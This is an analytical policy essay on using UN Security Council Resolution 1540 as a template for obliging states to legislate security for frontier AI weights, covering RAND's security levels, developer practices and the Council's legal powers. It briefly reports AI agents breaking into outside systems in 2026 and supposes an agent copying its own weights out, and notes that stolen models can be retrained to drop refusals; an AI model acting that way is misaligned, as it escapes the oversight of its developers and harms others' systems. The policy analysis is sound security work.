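# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 as a model for requiring states to pass AI weight security laws

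## What Resolution 1540 requires and what securing AI weights means

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004 and still in force, is binding on all states. It requires them to outlaw the possession of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists, traffickers and anyone else acting without a government's authority, and to count, guard and control the materials used to make these weapons.

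Resolution 1540 orders all governments to pass laws of a given kind, and the Security Council could in principle use the same form to secure AI weights. The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that hold its capabilities. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without its developer. A weight mandate would be a Council resolution obliging states to adopt laws that secure the weights of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. The Council has adopted no resolution on securing weights. Whether 1540 is a good pattern for one depends on what 1540 requires states to do and on what it takes to stop someone from copying the weights.

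### Why the Council wrote it

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people and left governments worried about what a similar group could do with a nuclear device or a pathogen. In late 2003 and early 2004, it emerged that A.Q. Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of private traders and workshops in several countries. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months later.

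The preamble alludes to both the attacks and Khan, though the resolution names neither. One recital expresses grave concern about terrorism and mentions the actors on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaida and the Taliban. The next is about illicit trafficking in weapons and related materials, which the Security Council calls a new dimension of the problem.

The treaties of the time did little to address either danger. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention bind only the states that join them, and Pakistan had never joined the nuclear treaty. They do not directly bind private individuals, such as a trader in centrifuge parts. The chemical and biological conventions do require their members to legislate at home, but the nuclear treaty has no general duty to make private proliferation a crime. Resolution 1540 requires all states,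 whatever treaties they have signed, to regulate the people under their jurisdiction. Because the Council relies on the trader's government to control the trader, the result depends on how well that government does it.

### The operative paragraphs

Resolution 1540 has a preamble and twelve numbered operative paragraphs. The last line of the preamble invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Council can bind all member states once it has found a threat to the peace. The opening verb of each operative paragraph indicates whether it is binding. Where a paragraph begins with "decides" and says what states "shall" do, they have a legal obligation. "Calls upon" introduces a request, and a state that ignores it may displease the Council but has not broken the law. Lawyers argue about borderline uses of "calls upon" elsewhere, but 1540 uses the two verbs so close together, once in the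 same paragraph, that the difference seems deliberate.

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-state actors who try to develop, acquire, manufacture, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles and other unmanned systems designed to deliver them. A non-state actor is a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority when carrying out such activities.

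Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-state actor from engaging in the activities listed in paragraph 1. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing those activities, or taking part as an accomplice. People usually describe this as a duty to criminalise, and in practice it amounts to one, but the resolution uses the word "criminal" only once, in a later passage on "criminal or civil" penalties for export violations.

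Paragraph 3 holds the domestic controls, and it is the part that a weight mandate would copy most closely. It covers the weapons and their "related materials", which means, roughly, listed materials, equipment and technology that someone could use to make them. States must:

- (a) account for and secure such items in production, use, storage and transport. For nuclear material this means material accountancy: measuring and recording holdings so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy;
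- (b) maintain physical protection, the barriers, guards, access rules and detection that stop theft or sabotage. The resolution gives this a single line;
- (c) run border controls and law enforcement that detect and prevent illicit trafficking and brokering;
- (d) control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, along with the financing and transport services behind them, check on end users, and punish violations.

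This wording matters for weights in two ways. First, the phrase "appropriate effective" applies to the laws in paragraph 2 and to all four controls in paragraph 3, but the resolution defines neither adjective. A state with one research reactor and a state with thousands of warheads can therefore comply by quite different means, and a government that has done very little can also claim to have done what was appropriate. Second, paragraph 3, unlike paragraphs 1 and 2, does not mention non-state actors. It aims to prevent proliferation in general, so controls that satisfy it should keep out a foreign government's agents as well as terrorists.

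In paragraph 4, the Council "decides" to set up a committee of all its members, at first for no more than two years, to report on how states carry out the resolution. It then "calls upon" states to send that committee a first report within six months. The decision creating the committee is therefore binding, but the Council only requests the reports the committee needs for its work. Later resolutions have extended the mandate of this body, known as the 1540 Committee.

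Paragraph 5, which is also binding, is a saving clause. Nothing in 1540 may conflict with or alter the rights and duties of states under the three weapons treaties, or the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The clause reassured governments that the Council was not changing agreements they had already made. It also shows that 1540 could build on decades of treaty practice and two specialised agencies, which had already worked out what accounting for uranium or declaring a chemical plant involves. No comparable treaty or agency exists for AI weights.

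Paragraphs 6 to 10 use softer language than the earlier ones. In paragraph 6, the Council recognises that national control lists are useful and calls upon states to draw them up where necessary. In paragraph 7, it recognises that some states lack the laws, experience or money to comply, and it invites, but does not require, states that have them to offer help in response to specific requests. In paragraph 8, it calls upon states to promote and fulfil the existing treaties, write national rules that carry out their commitments under them, keep cooperating through the agencies, and find ways to inform industry and the public about their obligations. In paragraphs 9 and 10, it calls for dialogue on proliferation and cooperative action against trafficking. The Council ends by saying it will monitor the results closely and take further decisions if needed. The resolution sets no penalty for a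 state that does nothing.

### What weights are, and what a thief gets

A current AI model consists of a fairly compact design, called its architecture, and an enormous set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step, using huge amounts of data, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in files, which can be copied like any other computer files.

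*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, is a standard reference on guarding them. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, namely computing power, data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). These figures are old, but the gap between them matters because a thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. He also needs to know the architecture, which he might be able to infer from the weights, and he needs hardware that can hold a model whose files run to terabytes. Getting that hardware would be difficult for a lone amateur but much less so for a well-funded group.

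Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's supervision. Much of a model's safety can lie outside the weights file, as it does with OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that ran commands on the host machine as soon as the browser opened a file. To reduce the risk of misuse, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens for abuse with classifiers, monitors tasks and can halt them, sets tighter limits on accounts that look risky, and restricts the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

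Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The classifiers, monitoring and account checks run on OpenAI's side, so a thief would run the model without them. The refusals are also a weaker barrier than they look. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help. That is a good score when a company is watching and can suspend the account after a few tries, but someone with a private copy can try as many times as they like and can also retrain the model to refuse less.

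The developer also cannot take the copy back, because patching its own servers does nothing to a file on someone else's. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model that spread online in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and guarding a particular copy of these open-weight models no longer has any value.

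People who already misuse AI through ordinary accounts are a reasonable first guess at who might want a stolen copy of a model's weights. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cyber operations over six months in which suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals used Claude, the company's model. Anthropic disrupted these operations, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running a stolen copy. The report is evidence only of motive, since misusing an account is much easier than breaking into a data centre. Competitors and rival governments have a further reason to want the weights, which can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, attributes its more ambitious security projects to the prospect that the world's best-resourced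 attackers may one day target the company. Anthropic also lists AI models alongside employees as insiders whose behaviour it wants to monitor.

Securing a model's weights does not protect everything worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, found that the know-how behind models is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, whereas a company can keep weights on a few servers and monitor access. An attacker can also take part of the weights' value without the file, by querying the model many times and training an imitation on the answers. RAND's list of attacks includes this method, called distillation.

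### RAND's five security levels

Whether weights are secure depends on who is trying to steal them. For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and bribery to armed break-in and military takeover. RAND then estimated how feasible each attack was for five grades of attacker and used the results to build a scale of five security levels. It defines each level by the attacker the weights must be secure against, and estimates the minimum security measures needed to reach that level.

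| Level | Attackers that a developer at this level can probably resist | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; access control on sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
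| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use; eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND words the higher levels more cautiously, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand attack. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and it expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could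 seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND also warned that its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a drafter who wrote "SL4" into a legal text would be using the scale in a way RAND did not intend.

Still, the scale can help us judge how ambitious a copy of 1540 would be. The terrorists and traffickers the resolution targeted are at most the kind of attackers SL3 is meant to stop. A weight mandate based only on paragraphs 1 and 2 could therefore require no more than SL3, which would leave weights exposed to intelligence services, the attackers most likely to succeed in stealing them. A mandate based on paragraph 3, which clearly aims to prevent proliferation, would have to require security above SL3, where experts disagree more.

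The scale also dates from 2024. It is still in use, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept its five levels in 2026 and only renamed them WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of levels for know-how. But what each grade of attacker can do may be changing. In RAND's analysis, states differed from other attackers partly because they had a large stock of zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. A model that finds such flaws by itself, as Astra did, could give a criminal gang some of that advantage. If so, the measures that protected a company from gangs in 2024 will not do so for long, and a law that fixed those measures in place would become outdated.

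### Where developers stand in 2026

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of AI developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found a commitment to securing weights in every policy it studied. It is harder to find out how far the developers have got on RAND's scale.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does not state which RAND security level the company meets. As of February 2026, Anthropic's most powerful models were under its own "ASL-3" protections, with the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic acknowledged that it could not assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May the company was sceptical that isolated networks, a central feature of SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test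 how much isolation would reduce productivity. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but had not focused on the physical security they would need. Its target date for broadly hardening its internal systems is July 2027. Anthropic describes the roadmap's targets as public goals, "not hard commitments".

OpenAI uses other standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to ISO 27001 and related international standards for information security, and to SOC 2 evaluations, a common outside assessment for companies that handle other people's data. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of weights while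 it was developing the Astra model. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that all work involving Astra now required its strictest safeguards and that a significant number of workloads remained on hold until they met the new requirements. OpenAI accepted delays to tighten its security, but the change also means that much of the work had been running below the standard it now thought necessary.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework has recommended protection in line with SL2 to SL4 for models that reach certain capabilities, with the level depending on the capability. These are targets and don't show which level the company meets today.

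Estimates of companies' actual security levels have to come from outsiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is good enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that most laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, and that no company states this publicly. The two estimates are close, and SL3 seems a fair upper estimate for most of the industry, but both are guesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes an incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Using the model is different from stealing its weights, but the incident shows that a company's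 security also depends on its suppliers.

### From substances to files

Resolution 1540 was written mostly for things that can be in only one place at a time. Someone who steals a kilogram of plutonium leaves a kilogram missing and has to get it past a guard and probably across a border. A thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, can send the copy abroad over a network, and can make as many more as he has storage for. Pathogens fall somewhere in between, since a trace from a vial can grow into a new stock. Plutonium can also stay in a vault, whereas a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet all day. Weights are easier to protect in some ways, because moving terabytes out of a building takes time and an owner can encrypt the file. These differences clearly affect the resolution's duties to account for materials, guard them and control borders, but do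 not obviously affect its bans on support and possession.

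## Establishing that the Council may legislate on AI weights

The Security Council has only the powers that the UN Charter gives it, and the Charter does not list making general laws among them. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 therefore had to argue that the Council had the power to order every government to pass certain laws. The sponsors of a resolution requiring AI weight security laws would have to make the same argument and also show that the theft of a computer file can threaten international peace.

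### Articles 39, 41 and 25

Under Article 39 of the Charter, which opens Chapter VII, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it may order measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and Ahlström, in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, a legal analysis for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI, notes that the Council has considerable discretion in deciding what counts as one. The preamble to 1540 opens with the finding that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security. That wording covers proliferation to governments as well as to terrorists. The leaders of the Council's members had already declared the same thing at a summit in January 1992, and the Council had repeated it in 1998 after India and Pakistan tested nuclear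 weapons.

Article 41 covers measures short of armed force and lists examples, such as interrupting economic relations. The list doesn't include ordering states to pass laws, but lawyers generally treat it as open. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took that view in the Tadić case in 1995, when it rejected a defendant's argument that the Council had no power to create a criminal court. Ahlström cites the decision in support of general obligations too. That seems to go too far, because the tribunal existed to deal with one set of wars. The case shows that the Council may choose unusual measures, but not that it may impose them on all states indefinitely.

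In Article 25, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". One reading of that phrase is that states must obey only decisions within the Council's powers. Some lawyers reject this reading because it would let each government judge for itself which decisions to obey. The Chatham House briefing paper *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004) adds that under Article 103 a binding decision overrides a state's other international obligations. A valid mandate to secure AI weights would therefore prevail over, say, a promise in a trade agreement not to restrict data flows.

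Governments disagreed about whether Resolution 1540 needed to invoke Chapter VII. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate on the draft six days before the vote, Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 already made the Council's decisions binding. If the sponsors insisted on Chapter VII, both wanted it to apply only to the first three operative paragraphs. Pakistan and Cuba feared that someone might later cite the reference to Chapter VII as permission to use force. Britain answered that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, and the United States said the draft was "not about enforcement".

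That reassurance creates a legal difficulty. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and it exempts only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. National legislation is a core domestic matter, so a sponsor who insists that a mandate is not enforcement weakens its claim to the exemption. The natural answer is that a threat to international peace is not a purely domestic matter, but that answer depends entirely on the Council finding such a threat under Article 39, which it has not yet done for AI weights.

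### From one crisis to every state

For most of its history, the Council used Chapter VII to deal with particular crises. For example, it imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 and later on the Taliban. Such orders have a target, and the Council can lift them once the target complies. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, instead obliges all states to suppress the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven and set up effective border controls (Stromseth, *The Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Role*). These duties do not depend on any particular conflict and have no end date.

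Szasz (2002), *The Security Council Starts Legislating*, gave the practice its name. It points out that the Council had for the first time used Chapter VII to order all states to act for a purpose broader than disciplining one country. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, makes the same distinction. During the 1990s the Council had administered territories, drawn borders and set up courts, but always to restore order after a conflict in a particular territory, whereas the duties in Resolution 1373 were "general and abstract". Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, adds that legislative resolutions, unlike the classic kind, have no foreseeable end.

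Resolution 1540 is legislation by all these tests. It applies to every state, concerns a kind of behaviour rather than an event, and puts no time limit on the duties in its first three paragraphs. Even Spain, a co-sponsor, said in the open debate that the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Japan, which supported a resolution, warned that a lawmaking Council should be careful not to unsettle the international legal order.

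Resolution 1373 followed an attack that had killed thousands of people a little over two weeks before. Resolution 1540, as Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst observe, responded to a threat that was real but less specific than usual, or perhaps anticipated it. A mandate on AI weights would go further than either, because no attack with a stolen model has forced the subject onto the Council's agenda and there are few agreed rules to borrow. Resolution 1373 took much of its text on financing from a 1999 treaty that few states had yet ratified, and 1540 could draw on the three weapons treaties. The Council has legislated again since, notably in Resolution 2178 (2014), which requires states to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorism. But these precedents all concern terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, so they are weaker support for a rule about commercial software.

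### The case against, and the replies

The most basic complaint in April 2004 was about consent. Indonesia said that states can only take on legal obligations voluntarily. *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004) said that the Charter did not envisage the Council assuming legislative and treaty-making powers. It added that India would not accept outside standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they conflicted with its constitution, interests or sovereignty. At the resumed *4950th meeting* (UN Security Council, 2004), Egypt argued that the Council had authority to safeguard the Charter and monitor compliance with it, but not to legislate.

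The standard reply is that states consented in advance by joining the UN and accepting Article 25. That works only if they agreed to let the Council legislate for them, which the objectors denied. France gave a more practical answer, that the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. The United States added that the resolution would not force any state to adopt a treaty it had not joined. Both points would help the case for a mandate on AI weight security, provided its text left governments a similar choice of means, but they would help much less if it prescribed a detailed security standard that only a few countries had helped to write.

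Some states also questioned whether the Council should be the body legislating. It had 15 of the UN's 191 members at the time, and the five with vetoes were also recognised nuclear powers. Pakistan, an elected member with nuclear weapons, said this made the Council a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament. The Philippines, also an elected member, said that "those who are bound should be heard", noting that most states had no such weapons to proliferate but would still have to carry out the duties.

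The sponsors replied that they had consulted for months, and the open debate was a concession. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak. But *Implementing Resolution 1540* (Olberg, 2006) reports that the five permanent members spent some six months on the text before officially sharing it with the ten elected ones. One country complained that it had to work hard to get a chance to speak and that the drafters then ignored it. A mandate on AI weights would face a stronger version of this complaint, because very few countries have companies that train frontier models, and the rest would be accepting duties to protect a technology they neither own nor control.

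The Council's unanimous adoption of 1540, which defenders also cite in answer to objections, shows that no member thought the resolution bad enough to vote against, but not that members agreed about the Council's powers. Pakistan voted in favour after three revisions but still maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the UN Security Council record of the final meeting.

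A third group of objections concerned treaties. Cuba wanted the subject handled in the established disarmament bodies, where every affected state could negotiate. Mexico worried about the precedent for "other new issues on the world agenda", a description that would fit AI weights. Singapore replied that a treaty would be ideal but negotiations could take years. Britain said nobody could know how long they would last or whether they would succeed.

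This impatience had some basis. Datan (2005) notes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that talks on a nuclear terrorism treaty in the General Assembly, where all members sit, had stalled before September 2001. Yet the Assembly adopted such a treaty in April 2005, a year after Resolution 1540. The treaty was no substitute for the resolution, because it covered only nuclear and radioactive material and binds only the states that join it. But negotiation was evidently less hopeless than it had looked, and supporters of a mandate on AI weights should be wary of assuming that a treaty on AI is out of reach.

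Finally, no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. India asked who would "monitor the monitors" if the same body wrote the rules and supervised them. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst say lawyers dispute whether a court can review Council decisions at all. Unless the International Court of Justice takes up such a case, states apparently have to treat any resolution as valid. This favors the Council but does little to persuade states that think it has gone too far.

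How states responded to the resolution may matter more than any of these arguments. Ahlström suggests that the main indicator of whether states accept a resolution that arguably exceeds the Council's powers is how far they implement it. By that measure 1540 made a fair start. Olberg counts 51 states that met the October 2004 deadline for first reports and 119 that had reported by June 2005. India, which had objected firmly, passed a law against trafficking in these weapons in 2005. But a state could file a report without having done anything new. Of the 48 reports Olberg examined, 18 mentioned no measure taken since the resolution, although he thinks six months was too short for most countries to legislate. A government may also comply because it wanted the controls anyway, without accepting that the Council had any right to demand them.

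Ahlström concludes that nothing in the Charter makes Resolution 1540 manifestly *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the Council's powers. This seems right, since the text of Article 39 does not limit the Council to particular situations, and those who think it does rely mostly on past practice. But Ahlström also records an argument that the Council may only make recommendations about the general level of states' armaments. Resolution 1540 mostly avoids this problem by concentrating on what people do without a government's authority. A weight mandate could run into it by accident if its drafters call frontier models weapons to prove a threat, because the mandate would then look like a general regulation of states' arms. It would be safer to describe what a thief could do with the weights.

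### The conditions that supporters set

Several governments supported Resolution 1540 only as an exception. Switzerland said the Council could legislate only in exceptional circumstances and in response to an urgent need. Algeria accepted that the Council had to act because there were no binding rules on a serious threat, but wanted treaty negotiations to begin alongside the resolution. New Zealand called the draft a stopgap. The Council has never adopted a formal test for when it may legislate, but these conditions are a reasonable guide to what hesitant states would ask of a mandate on AI weights.

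One condition was a gap in existing law. Weights clearly meet it, since no treaty requires states to secure them. But the gap in 2004 was narrower. Governments had already agreed that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were a danger and had made detailed rules for each other, but those rules largely did not cover terrorists and traffickers. With a mandate on weights, the Council would be writing the first international rules on the whole subject. This would make the mandate more useful, but also closer to the open-ended lawmaking that Mexico feared.

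Urgency is harder to judge. AI developers can release several generations of models in the time it takes to negotiate a treaty, and as models get better at finding software flaws, security that is adequate now may soon not be. A resolution creates the duty faster than a treaty would, but governments still have to draft laws, pass them and find people to enforce them. If stolen weights could cause a disaster within a year, a resolution that gives parliaments two years to act would do little to prevent it. Urgency is a better reason for the Council to act if the danger is likely to grow over several years.

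Supporters also asked for broad agreement. Spain preferred, but did not require, consensus and consultation with states outside the Council, while Peru thought the text needed the support of a critical mass of countries to be legitimate. Whether a mandate on AI weights meets this test can't be judged until there is a text to discuss. The lesson from 1540 is to consult other states early, because they resented hearing about that draft only after the permanent members had settled most of it.

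Resolution 1540 met the last condition least well. Switzerland wanted a provisional regime with a later review, and Egypt wanted the Council to deal with the subject only until states concluded an agreement. The Council gave the committee a two-year mandate but set no time limit on states' duties. Olberg mentions that the Council could instead have let the mandatory measures expire and encouraged states to negotiate a treaty.

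An expiry date would suit rules on weights better than rules on plutonium, because a rule about today's models may make little sense in five years. It would also make agreement easier for reluctant states. But governments may put off legislating if they think the duty will lapse. A fixed period of perhaps five years, renewable by a further Council decision, would give them less excuse to wait, though any permanent member could veto the renewal.

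### What the Council knew in 2004

Pakistan told the open debate that the threat of non-state proliferation "may be real, but it is not imminent", and that it was therefore not a threat to the peace under Article 39. Spain called it grave and imminent. The Charter does not require a threat to be imminent, but the dispute shows that the Council's finding depended heavily on evidence that states could recognise.

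Some of that evidence was about intent. Britain reminded the Council that Osama bin Laden had called obtaining nuclear weapons a duty, that his networks had experimented with chemicals and toxins, and that al-Qaida had trained recruits in Afghanistan to use poisons. Other evidence was about actual use. The Aum Shinrikyo sect had released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo metro in 1995, and someone had sent anthrax through the American post in 2001. Neither attack was on the scale the Council feared. The sarin attack showed that a group outside government could make such a weapon and was willing to use it. The FBI later concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, so they were evidence of the danger from insiders rather than of a terrorist group's ability to obtain a pathogen.

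The Council also knew of a working supply chain for nuclear technology. Datan describes the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Investigators traced the shipment to the Khan network. Pakistan told the Council that it had dismantled a proliferation network involving its own nationals. The case showed that private traders could sell nuclear technology and that national controls had failed to stop them. The customers were governments, so it was not evidence that terrorists were buying the technology.

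Some of the evidence that governments offered was weaker. Singapore said that terrorists' intentions were confirmed by the case of a man whom the Thai authorities had caught trying to sell radioactive caesium, but the case showed only that there was a seller. Pakistan argued more convincingly that nuclear weapons were much harder for a terrorist group to acquire than chemical or biological ones. When the Council acted, nobody outside government had obtained a nuclear weapon, but there had been real attempts, some small attacks and a large illegal trade.

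### The record on stolen weights

The comparable record for AI weights is much thinner. RAND counted two leaks, one of a Meta model and one of a Mistral model, and in both cases people the company had shared the model with seem to have passed it on. These were failures to control access rather than break-ins, so they do not prove that criminals or terrorists can break into a well-guarded developer. Both models are also now far behind the frontier. The more recent Mythos Preview incident, in April 2026, involved no reported theft of weights.

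There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or terrorist group stealing a frontier model's weights and using them to cause serious harm. Governments and companies may know of thefts they have not disclosed, since victims have good reasons to keep quiet. A sponsor of the resolution with such evidence would need to share at least some of it with the Council. Asking nearly 200 governments to pass laws based on secret intelligence would revive the complaints about decisions made in private.

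Evidence about what models can do is stronger. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that a frontier model can provide serious help with cyberattacks, but not that anyone is about to steal one. The misuse of Claude that Anthropic reported is evidence that people want this kind of help, but they got it through ordinary accounts. If the Council were mainly worried about such misuse, it would have more reason to regulate who may use a model and for what than to require states to secure weights.

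The same caution applies to the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into outside systems. Nobody had stolen these agents from their developers. The obvious lessons concern containment and testing, since securing the weights would not have kept the agents from attacking someone else's computers. The incidents are indirectly relevant to theft, because an agent that can break into one company's systems might help an intruder break into a developer's. That is a reason to doubt that present defences will hold. An agent that copied its own weights to an outside server would be direct evidence for a weight security mandate, even without a human thief.

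To show that the theft of a model's weights is dangerous, a sponsor would have to establish that the model can contribute to harm on an international scale, that the developer's safeguards prevent some of that harm, that a thief could escape those safeguards, and that someone capable of using the model has a realistic chance of stealing it. The evidence on safeguards is good, because account checks and monitoring do not apply to a stolen copy. Estimates of the chance of theft rest largely on expert judgement. The sponsor would also have to explain what a thief gains over someone who downloads an open-weight model.

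The easiest legal link would be to biological weapons. The Council has already found that their proliferation threatens international peace, so a sponsor could argue that stolen weights make this threat worse. Proving this would require more than showing that a model answers biology questions correctly. The most useful experiment would compare how far people with the model and people with only ordinary sources get in harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. It should also test a version of the model without its trained refusals, because a capable thief would remove them. A sponsor relying on cyberattacks could cite more direct demonstrations, but the Council would need to make a new finding that the kind of attacks these models make possible are grave enough to threaten peace between states, and not just expensive for their victims.

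The Council could make either finding on weaker evidence than this, and probably no court would stop it. In 2004, however, Resolution 1540's sponsors could quote a statement about proliferation that the Council's leaders had made twelve years earlier. Sponsors of a weight mandate could likewise start by asking the Council to declare, without yet ordering anything, that the theft of certain models would endanger international peace. The declaration would not require any state to pass a law, but governments would have to say publicly what evidence they found convincing.

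## Deciding which models and which actors a mandate covers

Two definitions in a footnote determine most of what Resolution 1540 covers. The UN Security Council wrote them "for the purpose of this resolution only", so a mandate on weights would need its own definitions. A drafter would naturally start from the existing ones, though, because governments have worked with them for more than twenty years.

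### The two definitions in the footnote

Resolution 1540 limits "related materials" to "materials, equipment and technology" that "could be used" to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A relevant treaty or multilateral arrangement must also cover the item, or a national control list must include it.

The condition about lists saved the Council a great deal of work. Governments had spent decades arguing about which pumps, alloys and chemicals to control, and the Council used the results without reproducing them in the resolution. Coverage can also grow as the lists grow, without a new Council vote. But an item on no list falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is.

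The condition about use is easy to meet because it depends on what an item makes possible, whatever its owner intends. A corrosion-resistant valve in an ordinary chemical plant can qualify. For AI, the most important word is "technology", which in export control usually means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a controlled item, such as blueprints and technical data. An engineer can send that information by email, so Resolution 1540 has always covered more than physical things.

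Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The test applies to each act, so a technician at a government enrichment plant has the state's authority when he runs the centrifuges but not when he sells one. A private company that builds missiles for its own government also has that authority, so the ban in paragraph 2 does not apply to it. That ban covers only weapons and their means of delivery. Private firms may hold related materials under the controls in paragraph 3, and many chemical companies do.

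If a drafter copied paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 and replaced "weapons" with "weights", states would have to forbid private companies to make or possess a frontier model without government authority. Nearly all frontier developers are private companies, and they usually need no licence to train or keep a model. Every state with a developer would therefore have to set up a licensing system before the ban took effect, or its own companies would be breaking the law. It would be simpler to ban people from taking, holding or passing on weights without permission and to require developers to guard them. Licensing the possession of models may be a good idea for other reasons, but it is not necessary for stopping theft.

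### Whether 1540 already reaches some weights

One reading of the footnote would make a new resolution partly unnecessary. If a state puts the weights of frontier models on its national control list, they become related materials, because weights are arguably technology and a capable enough model could help someone design a biological weapon. Paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540, which has bound states since 2004, would then oblige the state to account for the weights, protect them and control their export.

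One state, the United States, did list model weights for a while. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, added the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" to its control list as ECCN 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so US officials had classified weights as technology, as this reading requires. The control applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it excluded open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training exceeded that threshold.

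Weights were on the American control list for 22 months, but the control never had any practical effect because the government never enforced it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the US Congress's audit office, gives the dates. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies were due to comply with most of it from 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The text stayed in the regulations, however, and GAO found in May 2026 that it was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule, confirms that it removed 4E091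 and a related rule on foreign-made products.

The argument was at least defensible for the United States during those months. It now fails there because the government no longer lists weights. Another government could revive it by listing them, but the argument would face difficulties that the American case already had.

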